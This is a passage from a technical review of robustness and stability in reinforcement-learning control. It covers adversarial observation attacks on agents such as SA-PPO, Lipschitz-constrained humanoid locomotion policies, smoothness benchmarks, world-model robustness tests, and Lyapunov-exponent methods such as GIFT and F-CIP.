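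They also applied the penalty to DDPG, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. On a pole-balancing task, the attack cut the ordinary agent's return from 1,000 to 92. Under attack, the agent trained with convex relaxation still scored 1,000, while the one trained with the noisy search scored 423, so the method of finding the worst alteration can matter a great deal.

### Attackers that learn

These results depend on how good the attacks are. The 2020 attacks chose each alteration separately. An attacker that plans ahead can accept a small effect now to lead the agent into a situation where it fails completely.

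In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such an attacker with reinforcement learning. They held the agent fixed, treated it as part of the attacker's environment, and gave the attacker the negative of the agent's reward. The optimal policy for this problem is the strongest attack, but it is hard to learn when the observation has many entries, because the attacker has to choose a change to each one.

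Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the attack into two parts. One learns which direction to push the agent's action, and the other calculates an alteration to the observation that pushes it that way. An action usually has far fewer entries than an observation, so there is less to learn, but the attacker needs access to the agent's policy.

The next table shows how the same SA-PPO agents perform under increasingly strong attacks. The last column gives the return of ordinary PPO under the two-part attack.

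| Task | No attack | Strongest attack without learned planning | Learned attack on the whole observation | Two-part learned attack | PPO, two-part attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 | −356 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | −2,580 |

On Walker2d, the penalised agent at first seemed to keep 82 per cent of its return, but under the two-part attack it kept only 23 per cent and lost most of its advantage over ordinary PPO. On Ant, a four-legged robot, its return became negative. The agent was most robust on HalfCheetah, but even without an attack, the penalty reduced the return there by half from ordinary PPO's 7,117, compared with about a quarter on Ant.

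The return under any one attack is thus only an upper bound on the worst-case return. A low return proves that the agent is vulnerable, but an agent with a high return may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has found.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty weight κ to 1.0 on Hopper, the agent's return without an attack fell to 1,436. At every weight they tested, the penalised agent did worse under attack than one trained against a learned attacker.

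In one grid world example, an agent has to reach a target and avoid traps. Its policy is a table, so there is no fragile neural network to exploit, but an attacker can still make the agent run into a trap repeatedly by shifting its observed position by one cell. Smoothing a network does not repair a policy that is safe only when its observations are exact. In the grid world, a policy that used its past observations and actions almost eliminated the effect of the attack.

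They therefore gave the agent a memory, trained it in alternation with a learned attacker and kept a smoothness penalty. On Ant, this agent earned a reward of 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under the strongest attack they tried. The two-part attack reduced its reward to 220. Sun, Zheng and colleagues then trained an agent against their own attacker, and it earned 2,986 under the same attack.

### Lipschitz-constrained policies for walking robots

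Robotics researchers penalise the same sensitivity because policies trained in simulation often produce actions that jump from one step to the next, which real motors cannot follow.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, trained humanoid robots with PPO and the penalty

λ · E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖² ].

The gradient measures how strongly the probability of the chosen action depends on the observation. A strict Lipschitz constraint would limit the gradient's largest value over all states. That maximum is impossible to compute, so Chen and colleagues penalise the gradient's average over the states and actions the policy has produced.

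If the actions are normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation σ, this average equals ‖J‖²_F/σ², where J is the Jacobian of the mean action. The random action serves the same purpose as the random signs in GPLD, the smoothness penalty for Dreamer V3's latent states. If σ is adjustable, training could lower the penalty by increasing σ without making the mean action smoother. Because the penalty is an average of local slopes, a policy with a low penalty can still react strongly to a few alterations. SA-PPO's search for the worst case is meant to prevent this.

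Chen and colleagues varied the weight λ, with three seeds for each value. Jitter is the third derivative of the action over time.

| Weight λ | Action jitter | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.19 | 28.87 |
| 0.001 | 3.69 | 26.32 |
| 0.002 | 3.21 | 26.03 |
| 0.005 | 2.10 | 23.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 16.11 |

At λ = 0.002, the recommended value, the penalty reduced jitter by 92 per cent and return by 10 per cent. At λ = 0.01, the return was 44 per cent lower and the joints moved at about a quarter of their speed at the recommended value. Conventional smoothness rewards, which penalise fast joint movements and similar quantities, gave a return of 26.56 and a jitter of 5.74.

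Four real robots walked on smooth, soft and rough ground using policies trained with the recommended penalty weight. Chen and colleagues also pushed the robots and showed them recovering on video, but they reported no success rates and no comparison with an unpenalised policy. They did not test the policies against an attacker.

*DAMP*, a 2026 method for humanoid walking, still adds this penalty to PPO. The penalty's extra derivatives take up a lot of GPU memory, so Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, instead rescale the network's weights to limit how much each layer can amplify its input. They report similar performance on a humanoid while using less memory.

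### Smoothness against return

How much smoothing reduces return depends heavily on the task. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares seven smoothing methods with ordinary PPO on eight tasks, using nine seeds each. Two of the methods, CAPS and L2C2, penalise differences between the actions for nearby states. CAPS also penalises the change in action from one step to the next, while L2C2 also smooths the value estimate. LipsNet changes the network so that it learns how sensitive the action may be in each state.

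Christmann and colleagues recommend L2C2, alone or combined with LipsNet. They report that the combination made actions 26.8 per cent smoother, measured by the average frequency of the action signal, and reduced the return by at most 2.8 per cent. Both figures exclude two tasks on which the methods' results varied widely. The return fell from 170 to −281 on one of these, a lunar lander, and rose from 833 to 1,684 on the other, Ant. Their averages for Reacher, which they did not exclude, imply a loss of 3.6 per cent, slightly more than the stated maximum.

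Limiting only the last layer of the network, the same kind of method that worked for Shin and colleagues' humanoid, failed badly on a task in which a robotic hand turns a cube. The return dropped from 5,025 to 166, and the hand's actions hardly varied any more.

On a real four-legged robot, the differences between the methods shrank, because random variations in the training simulator had already made the ordinary policy smoother. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoids that imitate recorded movements, CAPS improved imitation accuracy the most, but a variant called Grad-CAPS suppressed rapid changes in action more consistently.

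A smoother action signal does not show that a policy copes well with altered observations. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work with Lipschitz-constrained policies on humanoids mainly aimed to reduce oscillation. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) tests Chen and colleagues' penalty and several others with noisy observations, but the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Barbara, Wang and Manchester provide more direct evidence in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*. They found that networks with a small built-in Lipschitz bound resisted disturbances, random noise and targeted attacks significantly better than unconstrained ones on a pendulum swing-up task and the video game Pong.

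### Smooth policies in chaotic closed loops

Nearby trajectories can still diverge under a smooth policy. An observation-smoothness penalty shrinks only the policy's response, ∂π/∂x, in the closed-loop Jacobian from the previous section. Even if that response is zero, the environment's own term, ∂f/∂x, remains and can still amplify small differences. For example, a policy that applies no torque to a frictionless double pendulum is perfectly smooth, yet the pendulum moves chaotically once it swings high enough.

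To stabilise an unstable system, a policy must respond strongly enough to changes in its observations. The one-variable system multiplies gaps by 1.1 − k, so it stays unstable for any k between 0 and 0.1. A penalty that lowers k from 0.3 to 0.05 makes the policy six times smoother but raises the exponent from −0.22 to +0.05, so gaps grow instead of shrinking.

A stronger response can even be the better defence against an attacker. Suppose the attacker may shift each observation by up to ε. For k between 0.1 and 1.1, the worst attack is a constant shift in one direction, which moves x to

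kε/(k − 0.1).

This is 2ε for k = 0.2 and 1.2ε for k = 0.6. SA-PPO's penalty, k²/2, is nine times higher for the policy with k = 0.6, although that policy withstands the attack better and has the lower exponent. With independent random noise, the policy with k = 0.2 does better, as in the earlier calculation with a noisy sensor.

The penalty does not necessarily make the policy respond too weakly, because the return term still rewards it for stabilising the system. The penalised DDPG agent, for example, balanced its pole under attack. Too weak a response is more likely when the penalty has a large weight or when instability only slightly reduces the return during training.

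In the walking tasks that Young and Pugeault measured, the trained policies' own actions produced the chaos, so a smoothness penalty might instead lower the Lyapunov exponent if those policies overreact to small differences. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Christmann and colleagues don't settle this, because they measured smoothness and return but not Lyapunov exponents. Sun, Zheng and colleagues note that the loss an altered observation causes depends on both the policy and the dynamics of the environment.

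### Tests of Dreamer-style agents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested agents with world models under noise, attack or changed surroundings, but none used a divergence penalty. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) trained a Dreamer-style agent to explore unknown spaces using a guided vehicle with a laser scanner. The table shows how much performance the agent lost under three random disturbances.

| Disturbance | DREAMer-VXS | SAC | TD3 |
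|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the laser readings (standard deviation 0.1 m) | 8% | 23% | 31% |
| Noise in the actions (standard deviation 0.1) | 12% | 28% | 35% |
| 20% of laser beams blocked | 15% | 32% | 41% |

The paper attributes the smaller losses to a world model that learns to filter out noise and a recurrent state that fills in missing observations. This explanation is plausible for random errors, but these mechanisms offer less protection against an attacker, whose alterations need not cancel out over time.

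Memory can also prolong the effect of an attack. In a Dreamer agent, a single altered image changes the latent state, and the recurrent network carries the change into later steps. The policy, the critic and the imagined rollouts all use this latent state. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on Dreamer-style agents in continuous control, gives this shared use as the main reason altered images affect more than the current action.

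*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) tested two attacks on four world models. The first aimed to make the model misjudge the current state, and all four were vulnerable to it. The second aimed to distort the predicted dynamics and worked on every model except r2Dreamer. The paper attributes this exception to the fact that r2Dreamer's dynamics predictor receives no direct input from the observation, so an altered image can shift the state from which a prediction starts but hardly changes how the prediction continues. For Cosmos 3, another of the four, the attacker could easily make predictions inaccurate but had difficulty steering them to a chosen outcome.

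Altered observations can harm performance even when the changes are not designed to do so. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested world models used for planning, unlike Dreamer, which trains a policy. In a task where an agent pushes a block into place, mild changes to the scene's appearance sharply reduced the success rate of most models. For one model, the distributions of prediction errors on successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even when conditions differed strongly from training, so a small error was a poor sign that a plan would work.

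*Flying on Imagination* (2026) examines Dreamer V3 on a drone that navigates with depth images in environments unlike those it trained in. It first compares how well the world model reconstructs the images, then how well the policy flies. In one demonstration, the drone loses its real sensor input partway through the flight and completes it using the world model's imagined state and depth images.

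Anyone adding an observation-smoothness penalty to a Dreamer agent would have to decide where to measure the response. Penalising only the actor's response to the latent state would leave out the encoder, which could still turn a small alteration into a large change in z. Penalising only the response to the current image would leave out the information that the recurrent network carries forward from earlier images. Leaving out past observations can greatly increase jitter. Chen and colleagues' policy also receives past observations, and when they penalised only its response to the current one, the jitter was 7.16 instead of 3.21, and the return was no higher.

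## Stabilising a trained policy by changing its reward

In April 2026, Young and Pugeault published GIFT (Global stabilisation via Intrinsic Fine Tuning), which continues training a policy that has already learned its task, but with a different reward. GIFT rewards the policy for correcting an arm that drifts off course, whereas a smoothness penalty only limits how strongly the policy responds to its observations. Unlike their earlier divergence penalty for Dreamer V3, GIFT does not change the policy loss and needs no world model.

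### Rewards that leave part of the state free

Young and Pugeault attribute much of the chaos to incomplete rewards. The reward for Humanoid Walk, for example, constrains only the torso's height, angle and speed. Two policies that move the torso the same way earn the same return, even if small differences in the arms grow under one and shrink under the other.

A system with two variables and two actions shows the problem:

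x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), y(t+1) = 1.1y(t) + w(t).

If the reward is −x², a policy with u = −1.1x and w = 0 is optimal. It brings x to zero in one step, but any gap in y grows by 10 per cent per step. Changing the reward to −x² − y² makes it worthwhile to control y too.

Trajectories can converge even if the reward does not constrain every state variable, contrary to what Young and Pugeault claim. For example, if a state variable y follows y(t+1) = 0.5y(t), the gap in y between two trajectories halves at each step, whatever the reward. Joint friction can have this effect in a robot. A reward for the torso also partly constrains the limbs, because a swinging arm moves the torso.

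A reward that favours one fixed location does not guarantee convergence. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on Pointmass and Cartpole, which have such rewards. These tasks also have fewer state variables than the Walker tasks, so comparing the tasks cannot isolate the effect of the reward. GIFT tests that effect more directly because the robot and the learning algorithm stay the same.

### The three stages of GIFT

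1. Train a policy on the ordinary task reward, with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Run the policy without action noise from 128 starting states, for 1,000 steps each. The observations from the run with the highest return become the reference trajectory.
3. Continue training the policy with the same algorithm, but only on a reward for following the reference trajectory. The task reward no longer plays any role.

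At each step, the algorithm finds the reference point closest to the current observation oₜ. The target τ(oₜ) is the point that comes next on the reference trajectory. The reward is

R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = 1 / (1 + κ² · ‖oₜ₊₁ − τ(oₜ)‖²),

with κ² = 17/3. It is 1 if the next observation matches the target, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1.

Suppose the agent observes a single quantity and the reference passes through 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. An agent at 0.6 is closest to 0.5, so its target is the next point, 0.9. Moving to 0.8 earns a reward of about 0.95, while staying at 0.6 earns 0.66. This choice of target therefore rewards progress along the reference.

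Cho and colleagues' tracking reward has the same form, but it uses a learned measure of distance and prescribes where the robot should be at every moment. By contrast, a walker in GIFT that is half a stride ahead can follow the reference from its current point in the gait. This avoids the conflict between walking and strict contraction, but it also means the reward does not close a timing gap between two walkers.

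GIFT does not compare neighbouring trajectories or calculate a Lyapunov exponent. Two trajectories that approach the same reference usually approach each other too, but they can stay close to it without converging on each other. The reward is still 0.986 at a distance of 0.05 from the target, so a closed loop could amplify a gap of 0.0001 between trajectories several hundredfold within this distance and lose less than 2 per cent of the reward.

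### Exponents and returns

Young and Pugeault applied GIFT to SAC and PPO policies for the Walker and Humanoid tasks. The table gives the largest Lyapunov exponents before and after, averaged over three seeds. The change columns are calculated from these averages.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | Change | PPO | PPO with GIFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 12 times lower | 0.0084 | 0.0065 | 1.3 times lower |
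| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 14 times lower | 0.0455 | 0.0526 | 16% higher |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 8 times lower | 0.1068 | 0.0635 | 1.7 times lower |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 11 times lower | 0.0116 | 0.0036 | 3.2 times lower |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 56 times lower | 0.0117 | 0.0048 | 2.4 times lower |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 51 times lower | 0.0096 | 0.0064 | 1.5 times lower |

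With SAC, the reductions are large compared with the variation between seeds. On Humanoid Walk, a small gap grew tenfold every 12 steps before GIFT. After GIFT, tenfold growth takes about 680 steps, so a gap of 0.0001 would reach about 0.003 by the end of a 1,000-step episode. On Walker Run, the same gap would still grow to about 4 if nothing limited it earlier.

The exponent fell by about an order of magnitude only with SAC, although Young and Pugeault describe the reduction as that large for both algorithms. With PPO, it fell by a factor of at most 3.2 and rose on Walker Walk, where the confidence intervals are wide enough that the rise could be chance. Among PPO policies that had learned their task, the clearest improvement was on Walker Run. Young and Pugeault do not explain why GIFT worked so much better with SAC.

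The next table gives the average returns on five of the tasks, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 975.7 ± 1.1 | 974.4 ± 1.3 | 960.5 ± 3.9 | 903.8 ± 41.8 |
| Walker Run | 758.8 ± 5.5 | 735.1 ± 26.0 | 656.2 ± 133.8 | 634.9 ± 125.2 |
| Humanoid Stand | 937.1 ± 16.8 | 961.7 ± 11.6 | 83.5 ± 30.1 | 13.3 ± 2.6 |
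| Humanoid Walk | 919.6 ± 12.6 | 939.7 ± 10.2 | 27.6 ± 5.6 | 3.7 ± 0.5 |
| Humanoid Run | 282.1 ± 14.2 | 345.5 ± 93.5 | 11.8 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 4.8 |

With SAC, GIFT had little effect on the return for the two Walker tasks and raised it on all three Humanoid tasks. Young and Pugeault report an average gain of 9 per cent on the Humanoid tasks, but most of this comes from Humanoid Run, where the result varied widely between seeds. The other two tasks gained 2 to 3 per cent. Young and Pugeault attribute the improvement to fewer falls and show an episode of Humanoid Walk in which the original SAC policy falls and the fine-tuned one stays upright, but they do not report how often each policy fell. The table's interquartile means also leave out the worst quarter of the results, where fewer falls would be easiest to see.

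With PPO, the return fell on all five tasks. It fell by only 6 per cent on Walker Walk and 3 per cent on Walker Run, but those two policies lost return without becoming much less sensitive.

These experiments support the idea that incomplete rewards contribute to chaos, at least for SAC. However, GIFT also trains the policy for longer. Young and Pugeault used the same settings for the first and third stages, which implies another 5 million steps for SAC and 60 million for PPO. They did not train a comparison policy on the original reward for the same additional time, so the extra training may explain some of the change in return.

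All 12 average exponents are still positive after GIFT, so the method did not make nearby trajectories converge on average. But for a walking robot, zero may be the lowest possible value, and a short measurement can give a slightly positive result when the true exponent is zero. If a gap grows steadily rather than exponentially and is 30 times larger after 1,000 steps, the estimate is ln(30)/1,000 ≈ 0.0034. The lowest values in the table may therefore come from closed loops that are not chaotic.

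After GIFT, five of the six SAC exponents are below 0.010, the threshold for a smooth return at SAC's discount factor of 0.99. PPO's discount factor of 0.995 lowers the threshold to 0.0050. Only the PPO policies for Humanoid Stand and Humanoid Walk have exponents below that, and neither policy can perform its task.

### Low exponents in failed policies

PPO never learned the Humanoid tasks. Its best average return was 83.5 out of 1,000, on Humanoid Stand. GIFT reduced that return to 13.3 and the exponent from 0.0116 to 0.0036. Judged by the exponent alone, this policy looks about as good as SAC with GIFT on Humanoid Walk, which has an exponent of 0.0034 but a return of 940.

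A robot lying on the floor, like the controller that takes no actions, can have a low exponent without any skill. Including failed policies in the average exponent can therefore make an algorithm look more stable than it is on the tasks it can perform.

GIFT makes this problem worse because it assumes that the best of the 128 runs is a good one. If the humanoid stays up for 80 steps in that run and then falls, the other 920 reference points describe a robot that is falling or on the floor, and the new reward for following them is just as high as for following the first 80. Since the task reward no longer counts, the policy gains nothing by standing up again. This may be why the return fell even further, although Young and Pugeault do not analyse these policies. Requiring the reference trajectory to reach a minimum return would be a simple safeguard.

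### A single trajectory as the target

Even with a good reference trajectory, GIFT makes the policy somewhat less flexible. Like a contraction penalty, it favours a single route even where several would work. If the goal changes between episodes, a reference trajectory towards the old goal is of little use. This problem does not arise in the Walker and Humanoid tasks because the same movement works in every episode.

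The movement with the highest return may also not be the easiest to stabilise. GIFT would choose a fragile gait that earns 972 over a sturdier one that earns 970. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the reference may pass through states that are inherently unstable or hard to control. They also expect poorer convergence from starting states far from the reference and in tasks where the observations omit important parts of the state.

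The last limitation affects even an ordinary walker, because the Control Suite's walker observations leave out the horizontal position, so the GIFT reward cannot constrain it. This doesn't harm walking, but an unobserved variable that matters for safety could drift in the same way.

The word "global" in the method's name overstates the evidence, because the Lyapunov exponent describes only tiny gaps between trajectories. Young and Pugeault also show that ten humanoid trajectories stay close together with GIFT and separate without it after an initial perturbation of 0.0001. They do not test how far the robot can deviate from the reference and still return to it.

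They also report no test with noisy observations, although their 2024 paper includes one for the Dreamer penalty. GIFT rewards accurate tracking and does not penalise strong reactions, which correct disturbances faster but can also amplify sensor noise. The lower exponents therefore do not show that GIFT policies tolerate noise better.

### Why the exponents are not comparable with those from 2024

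On Walker Stand, the Dreamer penalty lowered the exponent from 0.1688 to 0.0654, while GIFT lowered SAC's from 0.0433 to 0.0036. These results are not directly comparable because the algorithms, training settings and versions of the task differ. The 2024 experiments used the original Control Suite, while GIFT used a version from MuJoCo Playground, a separate collection of simulated tasks. The figures therefore do not establish that GIFT works better, or that SAC was four times less sensitive than Dreamer V3 to begin with.

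The two papers also measure growth differently. In 2024, Young and Pugeault used the Benettin procedure, which simulates slightly perturbed copies of the robot. For GIFT, they calculated the growth of an infinitely small gap by multiplying it by the closed loop's Jacobian at every step, rescaling it and averaging the logarithms of its growth.

Both methods should give nearly the same answer in a smooth system, but they may differ when the robot makes contact with the ground. A copy that is 0.0001 lower can touch the floor one step before the original, which immediately makes the gap between them much larger. The Jacobian describes the growth only of gaps too small to make one touch the floor before the other. Neither paper measures the same policies with both methods, which would show how much this matters. Comparing results with and without treatment within each paper is therefore more reliable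 than comparing results between papers.

### Putting the exponent in the reward

GIFT reduces the exponent indirectly, through a reference trajectory. In *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, Andrejev (2026) rewarded low exponents directly. The task was to keep a 30-centimetre pendulum upright by moving its pivot up and down, which can work if the movement is rapid. This system is known as the Kapitza pendulum.

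The reward was the negative of the largest exponent, measured over the previous 0.25 seconds. On its own, this reward had a trivial solution, which was to accelerate the pivot downwards faster than gravity and never stop. Andrejev therefore added a penalty for moving the pivot more than 10 centimetres from its starting height.

The pendulum was released at 10 degrees from vertical, already falling, and reached 15 degrees before the trained SAC policy brought it back. After that, it swung only about 0.01 degrees either way. A policy trained to minimise the squared angle also kept the pendulum up, but with much larger, irregular swings. The results come from a single simple system, and Andrejev does not report how they vary between seeds.

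Andrejev calculates the exponent in this reward from how a gap would grow if the pivot's acceleration followed a fixed schedule. This differs from the exponent of the closed loop, where the policy responds to the gap. For this frictionless pendulum, the two exponents under any such schedule add up to zero, so the larger cannot be negative in the long run, although it can be over a short window. A fixed schedule therefore cannot make the swings die out. The policy must have done this by reacting to the pendulum's motion, and the exponent in its reward does not measure that effect.

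### Rewarding instability that a policy can control

Researchers call an exponent open-loop if it leaves out the policy's response, and closed-loop if it includes it. This difference is essential for understanding *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, October 2026), which at first seems to do the opposite of GIFT because it rewards an agent for reaching states where small differences grow quickly.

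The Controllable Information Production (CIP) objective is the sum of all positive open-loop Lyapunov exponents along the agent's trajectory. Calculating it involves multiplying small differences in state by the environment's Jacobian, ∂f/∂x, evaluated at the states and actions the policy produces.

In the one-variable system, ∂f/∂x is 1.1, so CIP is ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095 per step for every policy. The closed-loop exponent is also 0.095 for the passive policy, but it is −0.22 for the policy with k = 0.3, so trajectories can converge even when CIP is high.

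CIP depends on which states the agent visits. Near the hanging position of a frictionless pendulum, a small gap oscillates without growing exponentially, so the exponent is zero. Near the upright position of a pendulum one metre long, the gap grows exponentially at a rate of about 3.1 per second. Maximising CIP therefore favours swinging the pendulum up and keeping it there, even without a reward for height.

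#### The reward at each step

Shah and Tiomkin (2026) introduced the objective in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* and maximised it with a planner. They calculated it backwards from the end of a trajectory, so it could not provide a reward while the agent was acting. Shah and colleagues derived a forward version, called F-CIP, for ordinary reinforcement learning.

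Suppose an observer is slightly uncertain about the state, and Σₜ is the covariance matrix of this uncertainty. At each step, the environment stretches or shrinks the uncertainty and the calculation adds one unit of noise in every direction:

Σₜ₊₁ = I + AₜΣₜAₜᵀ, with Aₜ = ∂f/∂x and Σ₀ = I.

The reward is the increase in the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which measures the volume of the uncertainty:

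rₜ = ln det Σₜ₊₁ − ln det Σₜ = ln det(Sₜ + AₜᵀAₜ), with Sₜ = Σₜ⁻¹.

Over a long trajectory, CIP equals the average reward per unit of time, halved because a covariance measures squared distances. With A = 1.1, the reward approaches ln(1.1²) ≈ 0.19 per step, twice the exponent. With A = 0.8, the covariance settles at 1/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8 and the reward approaches zero. The added noise thus prevents shrinking directions from cancelling the growth in others, so only positive exponents contribute.

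The reward depends on earlier steps through the matrix Sₜ, so the policy also receives Sₜ as input. This adds 171 numbers for a robot with 18 state variables.

#### Hopper and Walker

Agents trained only on F-CIP reached at least 98 per cent of the maximum height on four systems that start out hanging, including a triple pendulum and a simplified humanoid. For the humanoid, half of the training episodes began near the upright position. None of the four competing objectives, which reward qualities such as novelty or varied behaviour, averaged more than 68 per cent on any system.

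Shah and colleagues then trained a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker on F-CIP and gradually added a reward for forward speed. The table compares this approach with training on speed alone and training on the full hand-designed reward. The returns are calculated with the full reward and appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Robot | Training reward | Return | Speed (m/s) | Torso height (m) |
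|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | F-CIP and speed | 0.39 ± 0.38 | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | Speed only | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | Hand-designed | 0.52 ± 0.12 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Walker | F-CIP and speed | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Walker | Speed only | 0.10 ± 0.04 | 4.41 | 0.46 |
| Walker | Hand-designed | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 6.07 | 1.13 |

When rewarded for speed alone, both robots scooted along the ground. With F-CIP, they hopped or ran upright and earned about three quarters of the return from the hand-designed reward. The hopper's returns varied widely because the hand-designed reward drops to zero when the torso is too low, and some otherwise successful policies crouched below this limit.

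Agents trained with the competing objectives did no better than those trained on speed alone, but the comparison was uneven. They received the intrinsic reward only in the first phase and then trained on speed alone, whereas F-CIP stayed in the reward throughout.

#### Relation to GIFT

GIFT and F-CIP are compatible, because GIFT lowers the closed-loop exponent while F-CIP raises open-loop exponents. A robot that stands upright and corrects every push could do well on both measures. The failed PPO humanoid would probably do well only on GIFT's measure, since it had a low exponent but could not stand.

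However, F-CIP rewards control only indirectly, because an agent that loses its balance usually ends up in a more stable position, where its reward is lower. Shah and colleagues found that their pendulums could also collect reward by spinning freely, and their hopper by thrashing about. They prevented both behaviours by adding friction to the joints, which changes the environment but does not fix the objective.

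A theorem by Shah and Tiomkin states that under optimal feedback, the sum of positive closed-loop exponents cannot exceed CIP. This is only an upper limit, so a high CIP does not imply that the closed loop is stable. They note that the theorem need not hold for neural-network policies. In the one-variable system, a policy that pushes the wrong way, with k = −0.1, has a closed-loop exponent of ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18, almost twice the open-loop value.

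Shah and colleagues did not measure closed-loop exponents, so their agents' upright gaits may or may not be chaotic. An agent that drifts between upright postures can receive as much reward as one that always returns to the same posture.

The distinction also suggests a second explanation for the chaos in the Walker tasks. The controller that takes no actions had an exponent of zero, but that exponent describes only the dynamics around a robot that never gets up. A trained policy may amplify small differences because it reacts badly to them, or because it brings the robot upright, where differences grow unless the policy corrects them. Measuring the open-loop and closed-loop exponents along the same trajectory would distinguish these explanations.

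F-CIP needs the environment's Jacobian at every step, which Shah and colleagues obtain from the simulator. For real robots, they suggest taking it from a learned world model. The reward would then depend on whether the model represents instability correctly. If the model had learned a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 1.1 in the one-variable system, the long-run reward would be zero, so the agent would have no incentive to seek out or hold the unstable state.
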